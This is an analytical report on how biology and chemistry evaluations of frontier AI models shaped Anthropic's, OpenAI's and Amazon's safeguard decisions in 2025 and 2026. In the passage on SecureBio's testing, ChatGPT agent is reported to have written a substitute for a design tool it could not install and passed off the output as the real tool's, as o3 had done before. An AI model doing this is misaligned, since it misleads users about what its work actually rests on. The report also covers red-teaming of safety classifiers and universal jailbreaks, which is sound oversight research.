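Hong and colleagues had far more participants but ran into the same problem because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters reacted in much the same way, lowering their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused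 outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran a trial almost the same size as the invented one. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one person, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The zeros do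 suggest that most novices made no progress in five hours with either model. Reflection treated the trial as one input among several, rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" and released the weights.

Amazon ran a much larger trial, in which Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced. The researchers had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

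By that standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology, although the graders rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the model-assisted plans. Amazon set the standard beforehand, so it could not change the standard after seeing the results. But each condition makes uplift harder to find, so "no material uplift" means that nobody demonstrated it.

The radiological plans did meet the standard. Amazon then trained the model further, updated its content filters and repeated the test until the model's plans no longer met that standard. This is Amazon's own account, and it concerns filters rather than who may use the model. Still, it is a fairly clear example of an evaluation changing a safeguard, because Amazon tested the same model in four fields and strengthened its protections mainly in the one with the bad result.

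Anthropic's 2025 policy instead required stronger safeguards unless the danger could be ruled out, which is why Claude Opus 4 got ASL-3 safeguards. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that such models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but thought the decision largely justified because the tests could not rule this out either. The test results mattered, because low scores would have allowed Anthropic to rule the danger out. But if every later model also beats the experts, the rule will require safeguards for all of them, and it won't explain why a developer restricts one more than another.

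### Thresholds defined by a finished weapon

CB-1 and CB-2 both describe people who succeed in making a usable weapon. No ethical test goes that far, so staff have to judge the whole process from tests of its parts. Critics argue that this favours a verdict of "not crossed", even when nobody acts in bad faith. A developer needs evidence about nearly every stage to say that a model has crossed the threshold, but can say that it hasn't by pointing to a single stage where the evidence is missing or doubtful, and there will always be one.

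In 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic added protections even though no threshold required them. That was probably wise, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the CB-2 decision.

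The argument goes too far if it is meant to cover every threshold of this type. Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4 also described a complete process, yet doubt about whether the model had reached it led to restrictions. A threshold tilts the decision against restrictions when it sets a distant end point and the developer must also show that the model has reached it.

The critics propose keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each level would cover a single bottleneck and be based on a measurement, such as how long people with the model take to finish a stage or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to a safeguard for each level, so a gap in the evidence about other stages would no longer be a reason to do nothing.

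Google DeepMind already has something similar, an alert threshold. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached this threshold for weapons of mass destruction but not the critical level, and that the company deployed precautionary safeguards although its framework required only a response plan.

A low warning level would be triggered constantly. If "beats experts on questions about pathogens" were a warning level, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison would have crossed it, and acting on it might mainly inconvenience biologists. An attack may also remain very unlikely to succeed after a model removes one bottleneck. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has an even chance at each, the overall chance is about 3%. A model that makes one stage certain doubles this to about 6%. Whether that justifies restricting a whole field of science depends on how bad the attack would be,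 which can't be determined by measuring a single stage. Speed is also a problem, because timing people at a laboratory task requires a trial, and the quicker substitutes are the tests that keep saturating.

None of this defeats the proposal. Someone would still have to set each level, but they would do so before seeing the results and before there was a finished model to release.

### The Mythos 5.1 judgement

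Anthropic had to make another close judgment in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two versions, one for the public and one with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, which by then meant functionally replacing rare experts. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5.

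Outside researchers who examined the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached its conclusion, which rested mostly on experts' opinions of the model's strategic judgement, original ideas and technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, one unusually impressed or unimpressed expert could substantially affect the conclusion.

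The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not got the model's best performance in one automated test, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and an allowance of a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. Comparing a scientist's wages with the price of tokens is imprecise, and there is no obvious reason why the two budgets should match. But models often do better on hard problems when they have more computing power, and the model's score on this test still had room to rise. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how the score changes as the allowance grows.

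The most serious criticism was that the reviewers found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had assessed the chemical and biological risks or checked the unpublished evidence. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as its ability to act on its own, and it states in general terms that external testers contribute to its risk decisions. The reviewers suggested that an outside assessor could see all the unpublished evidence, question staff and publish a conclusion without revealing anything dangerous, and they cited SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow. Because the verdict depends on the opinions of a handful of experts, such a review would be more useful than another benchmark.

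## The first biological cases in 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied for the first time the safeguards their policies reserve for models that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in July. Neither company had established that its model crossed the threshold, and both had begun building the safeguards well before they had the test results.

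### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2, its ordinary safeguards, because it judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the biological threshold. The results in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* were closer to the threshold than that phrase suggests. In the two-day planning trial, outside participants averaged 24% with only the internet and 50% with the model, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups' scores rose about 2.1 times, and Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable. One employee scored 91% with the model's help, although every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

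The model scored 69.7% on an automated test of 13 subtasks involved in obtaining a virus. Under the thresholds Anthropic had set, a score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 and one above 80% would count as evidence for it, so the result was inconclusive.

Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, and sped up its work on classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's February launch to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to have faults that would take time to fix. Before releasing Opus 4, it paid outside testers to attack the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

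So evaluations influenced the decision, but the initial ones were of the previous model. Early results for Opus 4 may also have contributed, since Anthropic tested versions of it throughout training and gave no exact date for the decision.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May together with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic published these scores for the two models and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

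| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (score relative to internet-only group) | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
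| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The planning trial's result fell below Anthropic's threshold, which was a ratio of 2.8 between the scores of people with Opus 4 and those with only the internet. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so the Opus 4 group would have needed to average 70% to reach it. They averaged 63%, with a margin of 13 points either way, and each group had only eight to ten people, so the true figure could easily have been above the threshold. Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depended on Anthropic's judgement about the uncertainty and did not follow from the threshold alone.

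The ratio also depends heavily on how the plans are graded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 2.1 in February but 1.53 in May, because Deloitte, the consultancy that did the grading, had updated its marking scheme. Opus 4 looks like a large step up from the May figure, which is the fairer comparison, but only a modest one from the February figure.

Opus 4 did cross one threshold outright, on the first virology task, though its 83% was the best of five attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's February score of 69.7% is not comparable, because the test or its scoring must have changed since then. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks, yet Sonnet 4 scored below 69.7%.

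Scores on other tests hardly changed. Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Virology Capabilities Test, where both beat the experts, and slightly worse on the weapons questions. None of the models could design DNA fragments that assembled correctly and got past suppliers' screening.

The testers' impressions probably mattered as much as the scores. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. It still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

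Anthropic didn't know how much hands-on skill mattered, so it had little basis for arguing that a good written plan is harmless if the person using it can't do the laboratory work. Its own evidence was weak. In a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude, but even the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. The much larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave the argument more support, but only after Anthropic had made this decision.

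Sonnet 4 is the nearest thing to a control, because Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4 and could have put the new classifiers on it as well. Anthropic used them only on Opus 4, which had the more worrying results, and this supports the view that the evaluations mattered. However, both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the range where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation, and its planning trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one released. Anthropic therefore accepted more doubt about Sonnet 4 than about Opus 4. It had also always intended the protections for its most advanced model, so ranking the models by general ability, without any biology tests, would have produced the same split.

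### What Anthropic blocked

Anthropic started from a written list that sorted uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to weapons. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, the field in which Anthropic had run its own tests. It relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes for chemical weapons, and on tests by the US Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological weapons.

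When it announced the measures, Anthropic said it wanted to stop extended help with a whole weapons project, not block single facts that anyone can look up. Its main concern was universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic re-ran the biology prompts from its ordinary safety tests.

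The restriction therefore matched the concern in scope, as one would expect if the evaluations had prompted it. (The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2026 were much broader.) The company also said that it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had been improving the protections since introducing them, so they were no longer provisional.

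### Complaints about weakened commitments

ASL-3 also requires better protection against theft of the weights, and critics accused Anthropic of loosening this requirement just in time to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. It no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop theft by employees who had any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic described such people as sophisticated insiders and called the change minor. Outsiders could not check whether it was, because they did not know how many employees had this access.

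This change relaxed a requirement for protection against theft. It did not alter what customers could do or the biological threshold, so it weakens the trigger reading less than a late change to the threshold would have. Still, if a company can relax a requirement days before it has to meet it, the company's readiness to comply is shaping the rule as well as being shaped by it.

The other complaint was about Anthropic's September 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, the next level, by the time it reached ASL-3. Critics pointed out that Anthropic now had a model under ASL-3 and had not published the definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that changes needed the board's approval. Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for the next level. Its change log does list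 one, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

That answers only part of the complaint, because the original promise also covered the tests that would warn of the next level, and these were missing. Anthropic explained the October 2024 revision in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, but few people would have found it there. In 2026 it acknowledged that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined. This gap matters for Opus 4 because Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 while calling its work on that level's threats "preliminary".

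### OpenAI's preparations

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025 and classed it below High in biology, even though it outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the same test. On 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach High. It had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on o3 and other models, and had used the experience to improve its filters and human review. o3 users were therefore already subject to some of the restrictions meant for a High model, while OpenAI still classed o3 below that level.

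ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, but conceded in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### How ChatGPT agent compared with o3

Critics soon noticed that the agent's scores were much like o3's, which is largely true on OpenAI's own biology tests. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology troubleshooting, a test on which even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. It got the best score of any model at finding errors in 108 laboratory protocols, but remained below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, every model OpenAI tested scored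 between 63% and 80%. Four in five PhD experts scored 63% or lower, and experts answering by consensus scored 80%.

Outside testers at SecureBio saw more of a difference. They found the agent better than o3 at tasks that depended on finding and combining sources, and roughly equal on other tasks. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had been no better than o3 and each question had been equally hard, it would have got four or more right only about 5% of the time. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model. On two other small sets of questions the agent scored below o3, apparently because OpenAI changed the product during testing and the agent began answering after only a few seconds' reasoning.

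SecureBio's virologists also reported that the agent could complete several linked requests in one go and was better than earlier models at finding obscure publications. When it failed to install one biological design tool, it wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real tool's. o3 had done much the same after similar failures.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours with a version of the agent without safeguards. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and saw substantial uplift, above all for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Undergraduates would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. This weakens the case for the High classification, because OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, although the experts did think that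 a resourceful, persistent novice could be a real threat.

### The novice quizzes

OpenAI published one comparison of people with and without the agent. Participants with no background in biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use a search engine for both quizzes and the agent for only one. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. The average score on anthrax was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

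The study was large enough to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which OpenAI counted as a large effect. The company then tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that, and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These mean that if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, the measured effect would have been this low only about 5% of the time for abrin and 1% for anthrax. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The published figures imply that the abrin difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

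But the participants used the ordinary product with its safeguards on. Someone whose question the agent refuses will do about as well as someone without the agent, however much the underlying model knows. OpenAI therefore presented the quizzes as a test of its safeguards, and they cannot show whether the High classification was justified. Anthropic's trial used a model without safeguards, so the two sets of results are not comparable. In the same month, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have reported a trial of this kind.

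### Why the classification changed

One explanation is that the agent really was more dangerous than o3. SecureBio's findings partly support this, because gathering scattered information is a large part of what a novice would need help with. In OpenAI's cyber tests, the agent also scored about the same as o3, and there OpenAI kept it below High. OpenAI upgraded the agent only in the field where outside experts had reported new abilities and o3 had already come close to the threshold.

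OpenAI described its decision as precautionary. It wrote that its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of improvements that each look minor can together move a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI treated the agent as High and not o3. There was no definitive evidence about o3 either, and a precautionary rule applied in April would probably have classified it as High too. Critics complained that OpenAI had never explained why o3's high virology score did not amount to meaningful help.

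The timing fits a third explanation, that the safeguards happened to be ready. Under OpenAI's framework, classifying o3 as High in April might have delayed its release. By July, the same label was much less of an obstacle to release. The UK AI Security Institute had begun attacking the safeguards while they were still running on o3, and over four rounds it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven before the release.

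The readiness of safeguards can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI still described o3 as below High in June, when the model already had early safeguards. But reclassifying o3 then would have meant admitting that a High model had been on sale since April. Internal records of the discussions about o3 might resolve the question. Without them, the most likely explanation is that o3 was already a borderline case, that the agent added a little capability, and that OpenAI could classify more cautiously once it had safeguards ready.

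The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. Its results were ambiguous in both February and May, but it chose ASL-2 in February, when its classifiers were unfinished, and ASL-3 in May, when they were working. However, its results changed much more between those months than OpenAI's did between o3 and ChatGPT agent, and it did not apply the finished classifiers to Sonnet 4. The evidence that evaluations were one of the causes of the restrictions is therefore stronger for Opus 4 than for ChatGPT agent.

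None of this means that either company acted in bad faith. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). A company can hold that view and still find it easier to act on when the safeguards exist.

### Restricted content, open sales

OpenAI imposed broader restrictions than Anthropic. It trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical instructions in areas of biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, including some vaccine research. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model screens the answers before users can see them. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 84% of the answers it should have blocked, but about a third of those it flagged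 were harmless. OpenAI bans users who try to get help with a biological weapon, and it was building a trusted access programme for vetted researchers.

Yet both companies sold their products widely. Anybody could pay for Opus 4 and use it for programming, and ChatGPT agent was OpenAI's entry into what Nolan called a race among technology companies to sell AI agents. Most customers had no reason to ask for what the filters blocked. Anthropic later said that it had introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost to the company, and its early tests suggested that the classifiers only moderately increased the computing needed to run the model. Because precautions cost both companies fairly little, these cases are weak evidence of what either would do if a doubtful test result threatened a large part of its sales.

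## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model at two levels of access

Anthropic designed its 2025 classifiers not to interfere with ordinary biologists' work. But Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, routed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's policy did not require this, because the company had judged that the new model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The release is therefore a good case for asking whether an evaluation can lead to a restriction that no rule requires.

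### How the two versions differed

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to the software defenders who already had its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Fable 5 kept the narrow classifiers that had blocked help with weapons since Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic added new ones that detected whole topics. When one of these detected a question about biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the app told the user. If the question came through the programming interface, the request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had switched on this fallback. Other new classifiers covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model or build a rival to it.

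Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's safeguards separately for different groups of users. At launch, it lifted the cyber safeguards for software defenders, and it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers in the following weeks. Outside biologists therefore couldn't use the model without its biology safeguards on launch day.

In Anthropic's early data, the new classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers all users, including the many who never ask about biology.

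### What the tests found

Three automated tests concerned known weapons. The first consisted of two long virology tasks, in which the model plans how to obtain a virus. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on either task as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task and 0.91 on the second. Anthropic attributed the 0.77, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81, to shorter answers that skipped steps worth marks. On the second test, the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and get past suppliers' screening. It succeeded for 2 of 10 pathogens, while Anthropic's lower threshold for concern is all 10.

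These scores can't explain why Anthropic widened its restrictions in June. Mythos Preview had scored 0.57 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Opus 4.8, the model that took over Fable 5's biology questions, scored more than twice the expert average.

Two further tests, built with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, measured abilities that might help with novel weapons. In one, the model received RNA sequences and their scores from an experiment whose purpose it did not know. It had to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones with the highest scores it could. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of their performance and another at the level of the best performer. Mythos 5's average over eight attempts passed the first benchmark for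 both prediction and design, and in one attempt it designed a better sequence than any human had.

The other test used a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model estimated how likely each of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell was to assemble properly. Mythos 5 passed the benchmark, which required it to outperform ESM-2, a specialised protein model, by reasoning alone. Its predictions also did not get worse when Anthropic supplied training data about a different type of the virus, although such data had misled earlier models into worse predictions. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

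Anthropic used the viral-shell test as its public example when it explained the wider biology restrictions. The announcement stressed that Mythos-class models had beaten specialised protein models using biological reasoning alone. That was true, but according to Anthropic's own results, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, including Opus 4.8, had also passed this benchmark. The announcement left out the only new result, which was the models' resistance to misleading data.

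The exercises with people gave Anthropic more cause for concern. In one, six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using language models. Each pair designed a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists. The other three specialised in plant disease, and two of them were world-leading experts on this fungus or the disease it causes. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

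Anthropic considered this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability, because CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Every team had Mythos 5, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. If the six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five. That fits Anthropic's reading, which is only that the specialists had lost their advantage, but six teams are too few to tell a lost advantage from a reduced one. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, and the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell whose plans were whose.

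In another exercise, Anthropic had five teams of three people develop catastrophic biological attack scenarios with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic described the uplift over the internet-only group as significant, though a comparison group of three provides only weak evidence. Several expert red-teamers said the model supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

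### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 not crossed

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might now replace world-leading specialists in a few areas, but saw two weaknesses as disqualifying for CB-2.

One was that the model rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new, although it reliably recombined and extended published knowledge. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. It also favoured over-complicated designs.

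The other was poor strategic judgement. Mythos 5 tended to accept the user's framing. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. It also gave optimistic timelines that it withdrew when challenged, and did not account for how errors compound over a long project.

Anthropic added that models usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science from a model takes both scientific expertise and skill with language models. These are fair points, but a well-resourced team, the kind of attacker that CB-2 concerns, is the most likely to have both the expertise and the skill. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it could not check the model's biological designs in a laboratory. This is a limitation of the tests, which leave open whether the designs would have worked in practice.

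The verdict also depended on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had rewritten in May. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems close to the "significant help" of the February wording, so the model might well have met that half of the old definition. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the resulting weapon could be far more destructive than COVID-19, which none of the June tests measured.

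### What "CB-1 by default" means

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, the lower threshold for known weapons, and kept the ASL-3 protections on Fable 5. It based this on the exercises with people and on the model's general strength compared with earlier models for which it had been unable to rule out CB-1. For those reasons, it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It did not base the decision on the new virology scores, which in its view lent only "some support".

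As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wanted evidence that the model lacked the ability, not evidence that it had it. This is sensible up to a point, because if a company could not rule out a dangerous ability in a weaker model, a stronger one from the same line probably hasn't lost it.

But with a default like this, the new automated tests have very little effect on the classification. Mythos 5's score of 0.77 fell below Anthropic's own benchmark, and the classification stayed the same. If the model had also done badly on the other two automated tests, Anthropic would probably have looked for a fault in the tests before removing any safeguards. Anthropic used a shorter version of the argument for Opus 5, released in July, saying that the model was broadly more capable than models like Sonnet 4.6, which the company had already "conservatively treated" as CB-1.

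The chain of comparisons leads back to Claude Opus 4, whose test results did help decide the restrictions. The restrictions on known weapons therefore still result from evaluations, but mostly from those done in 2025. To reverse them, Anthropic would need convincing evidence of safety, such as a large laboratory trial in which novices gained nothing from a current model. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't provide that evidence, because it tested models from mid-2025.

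### Wider restrictions without a crossed threshold

Anthropic's policy requires wider protections only at CB-2, and Fable 5 got them although the company had decided that the underlying model fell short.

There is good reason to think the evaluations informed this decision. Anthropic said it no longer trusted its narrow classifiers because well-resourced attackers might seek help with highly risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. Both reasons match what the exercises found. The old classifiers were built around a list of weapons-related topics, which suits the threat of a novice trying to copy a known weapon. An expert team working on something new would ask questions that look like ordinary research, and a list of prohibited topics would miss most of them. When the tests suggested that the model helped experts, Anthropic restricted the kind of question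 that experts ask.

Anthropic also gave up more with this decision than with its 2025 precautions. Most customers of Claude Opus 4 never noticed the classifiers, but Fable 5 offered people working in biology almost no improvement over Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the field where AI could do the most good, so it had little reason to restrict the model there just to appear cautious.

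However, no rule required Anthropic to act, and an outsider with both the policy and the test results could not have predicted what it would do. Anthropic had not named a score or exercise finding at which it would restrict research biology. It also did not have to explain why its threshold for acting was lower than its threshold for declaring CB-2 crossed. If it had released Fable 5 with only the narrow classifiers, it could have defended that choice by citing the same system card, and it would not have broken its policy.

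The evaluations also do not explain how broad the restriction was. They account for the limits on advanced research, but Anthropic had not found it dangerous for Fable 5 to explain a blood test. Most of the remaining restriction was due to the launch schedule. Anthropic said openly that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad, and it later estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

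The two explanations are compatible, since a company can use its discretion and still respond to evidence. The case rules out the trigger reading for this restriction. The input reading is possible but not yet proved, since proving it would require showing that Anthropic would have acted differently if the exercises had gone differently. Anthropic had also been preparing stronger safeguards for a general release since April, when it withheld Mythos Preview, and it has not said when it decided to include most of biology.

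The CB-2 verdict made less difference to ordinary users than one might expect, because Fable 5 already had roughly the kind of protection that CB-2 calls for. But a fallback cannot stop someone who has stolen the weights, and Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have "a significant chance" of obtaining the unrestricted biological abilities. The company kept its existing ASL-3 security and said it was working on better protection.

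### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to allow or restrict, to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

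Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Professional biologists gained little from the update. They were to get access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic's trusted access scheme for vetted researchers.

When Anthropic announced the change, it repeated that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. It did not justify the change by lowering its estimate of what the model could do. The lack of a new test is only weak evidence that the original test was a pretext, because Anthropic had called the safeguards too broad on the day it introduced them, and the restrictions it removed in August covered uses it had never claimed were dangerous.

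The 85% figure also shows how much of the original restriction was a margin for error. Of every 100 biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a fallback model at launch, it would now pass on about 15, and Anthropic regards nearly all of the other 85 as harmless. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the figure more narrowly, as an 85% fall in how often the classifier fired on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is the accurate one, the fall in all biology fallbacks was probably smaller, since the classifier was still meant to catch research questions.

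### Do restrictions rise with measured ability?

If evaluations drive restrictions, more capable models should be more tightly restricted. The Claude models of 2026 allow a rough test because one company built them all and released them within about six months. In the table, "narrow" means the ASL-3 classifiers that block help with weapons, and "wide" means the public version also restricts research biology. For the Mythos models, the scores come from the version with looser safeguards, while the last column describes the matching Fable model.

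| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | 24-hour protein design | Public biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | – | Narrow |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | – | Narrow (inferred) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | – | Wide |
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | – | Narrow |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.58 (updated test) | 79.1% | Wide |
| Opus 5.5 | – | 82.6% | Probably wide |
| Mythos 5.2 | – | 85.1% | Wide |

Sonnet 5 fits the expected pattern. It scored lowest on virology, and Anthropic judged that it did not advance the frontier of capability. Anthropic later said it had expanded the safeguards on Mythos 5 and 5.1 relative to "weaker models, including Opus 5", which suggests that Sonnet 5's safeguards are narrow.

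Opus 5 does not fit this pattern, at least on its scores. Anthropic reported 0.80 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, so Opus 5 reached the notable level on both, while Mythos 5 had passed it on only one. Opus 5 also did slightly better than Mythos 5 on the RNA task. On the viral-shell task, it matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition, and it handled misleading data even better than Mythos 5, which had stood out for this in June. Yet Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as Opus 4.8, and its biology and chemistry questions do not fall back to another model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's reason is that Opus 5 is less dangerous in those fields.

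Small differences in these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test in September, Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, so the two models changed places. On the DNA-design test, the models rank almost in reverse. Opus 5 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens and Opus 4.8 did about as well, while Mythos 5 succeeded for 2 and Mythos 5.1 for 1. Anthropic doubts that this test reflects real success and plans to drop it. But if the scores are too noisy to show that Opus 5 is stronger than Mythos 5, they are also too noisy to show that it is weaker.

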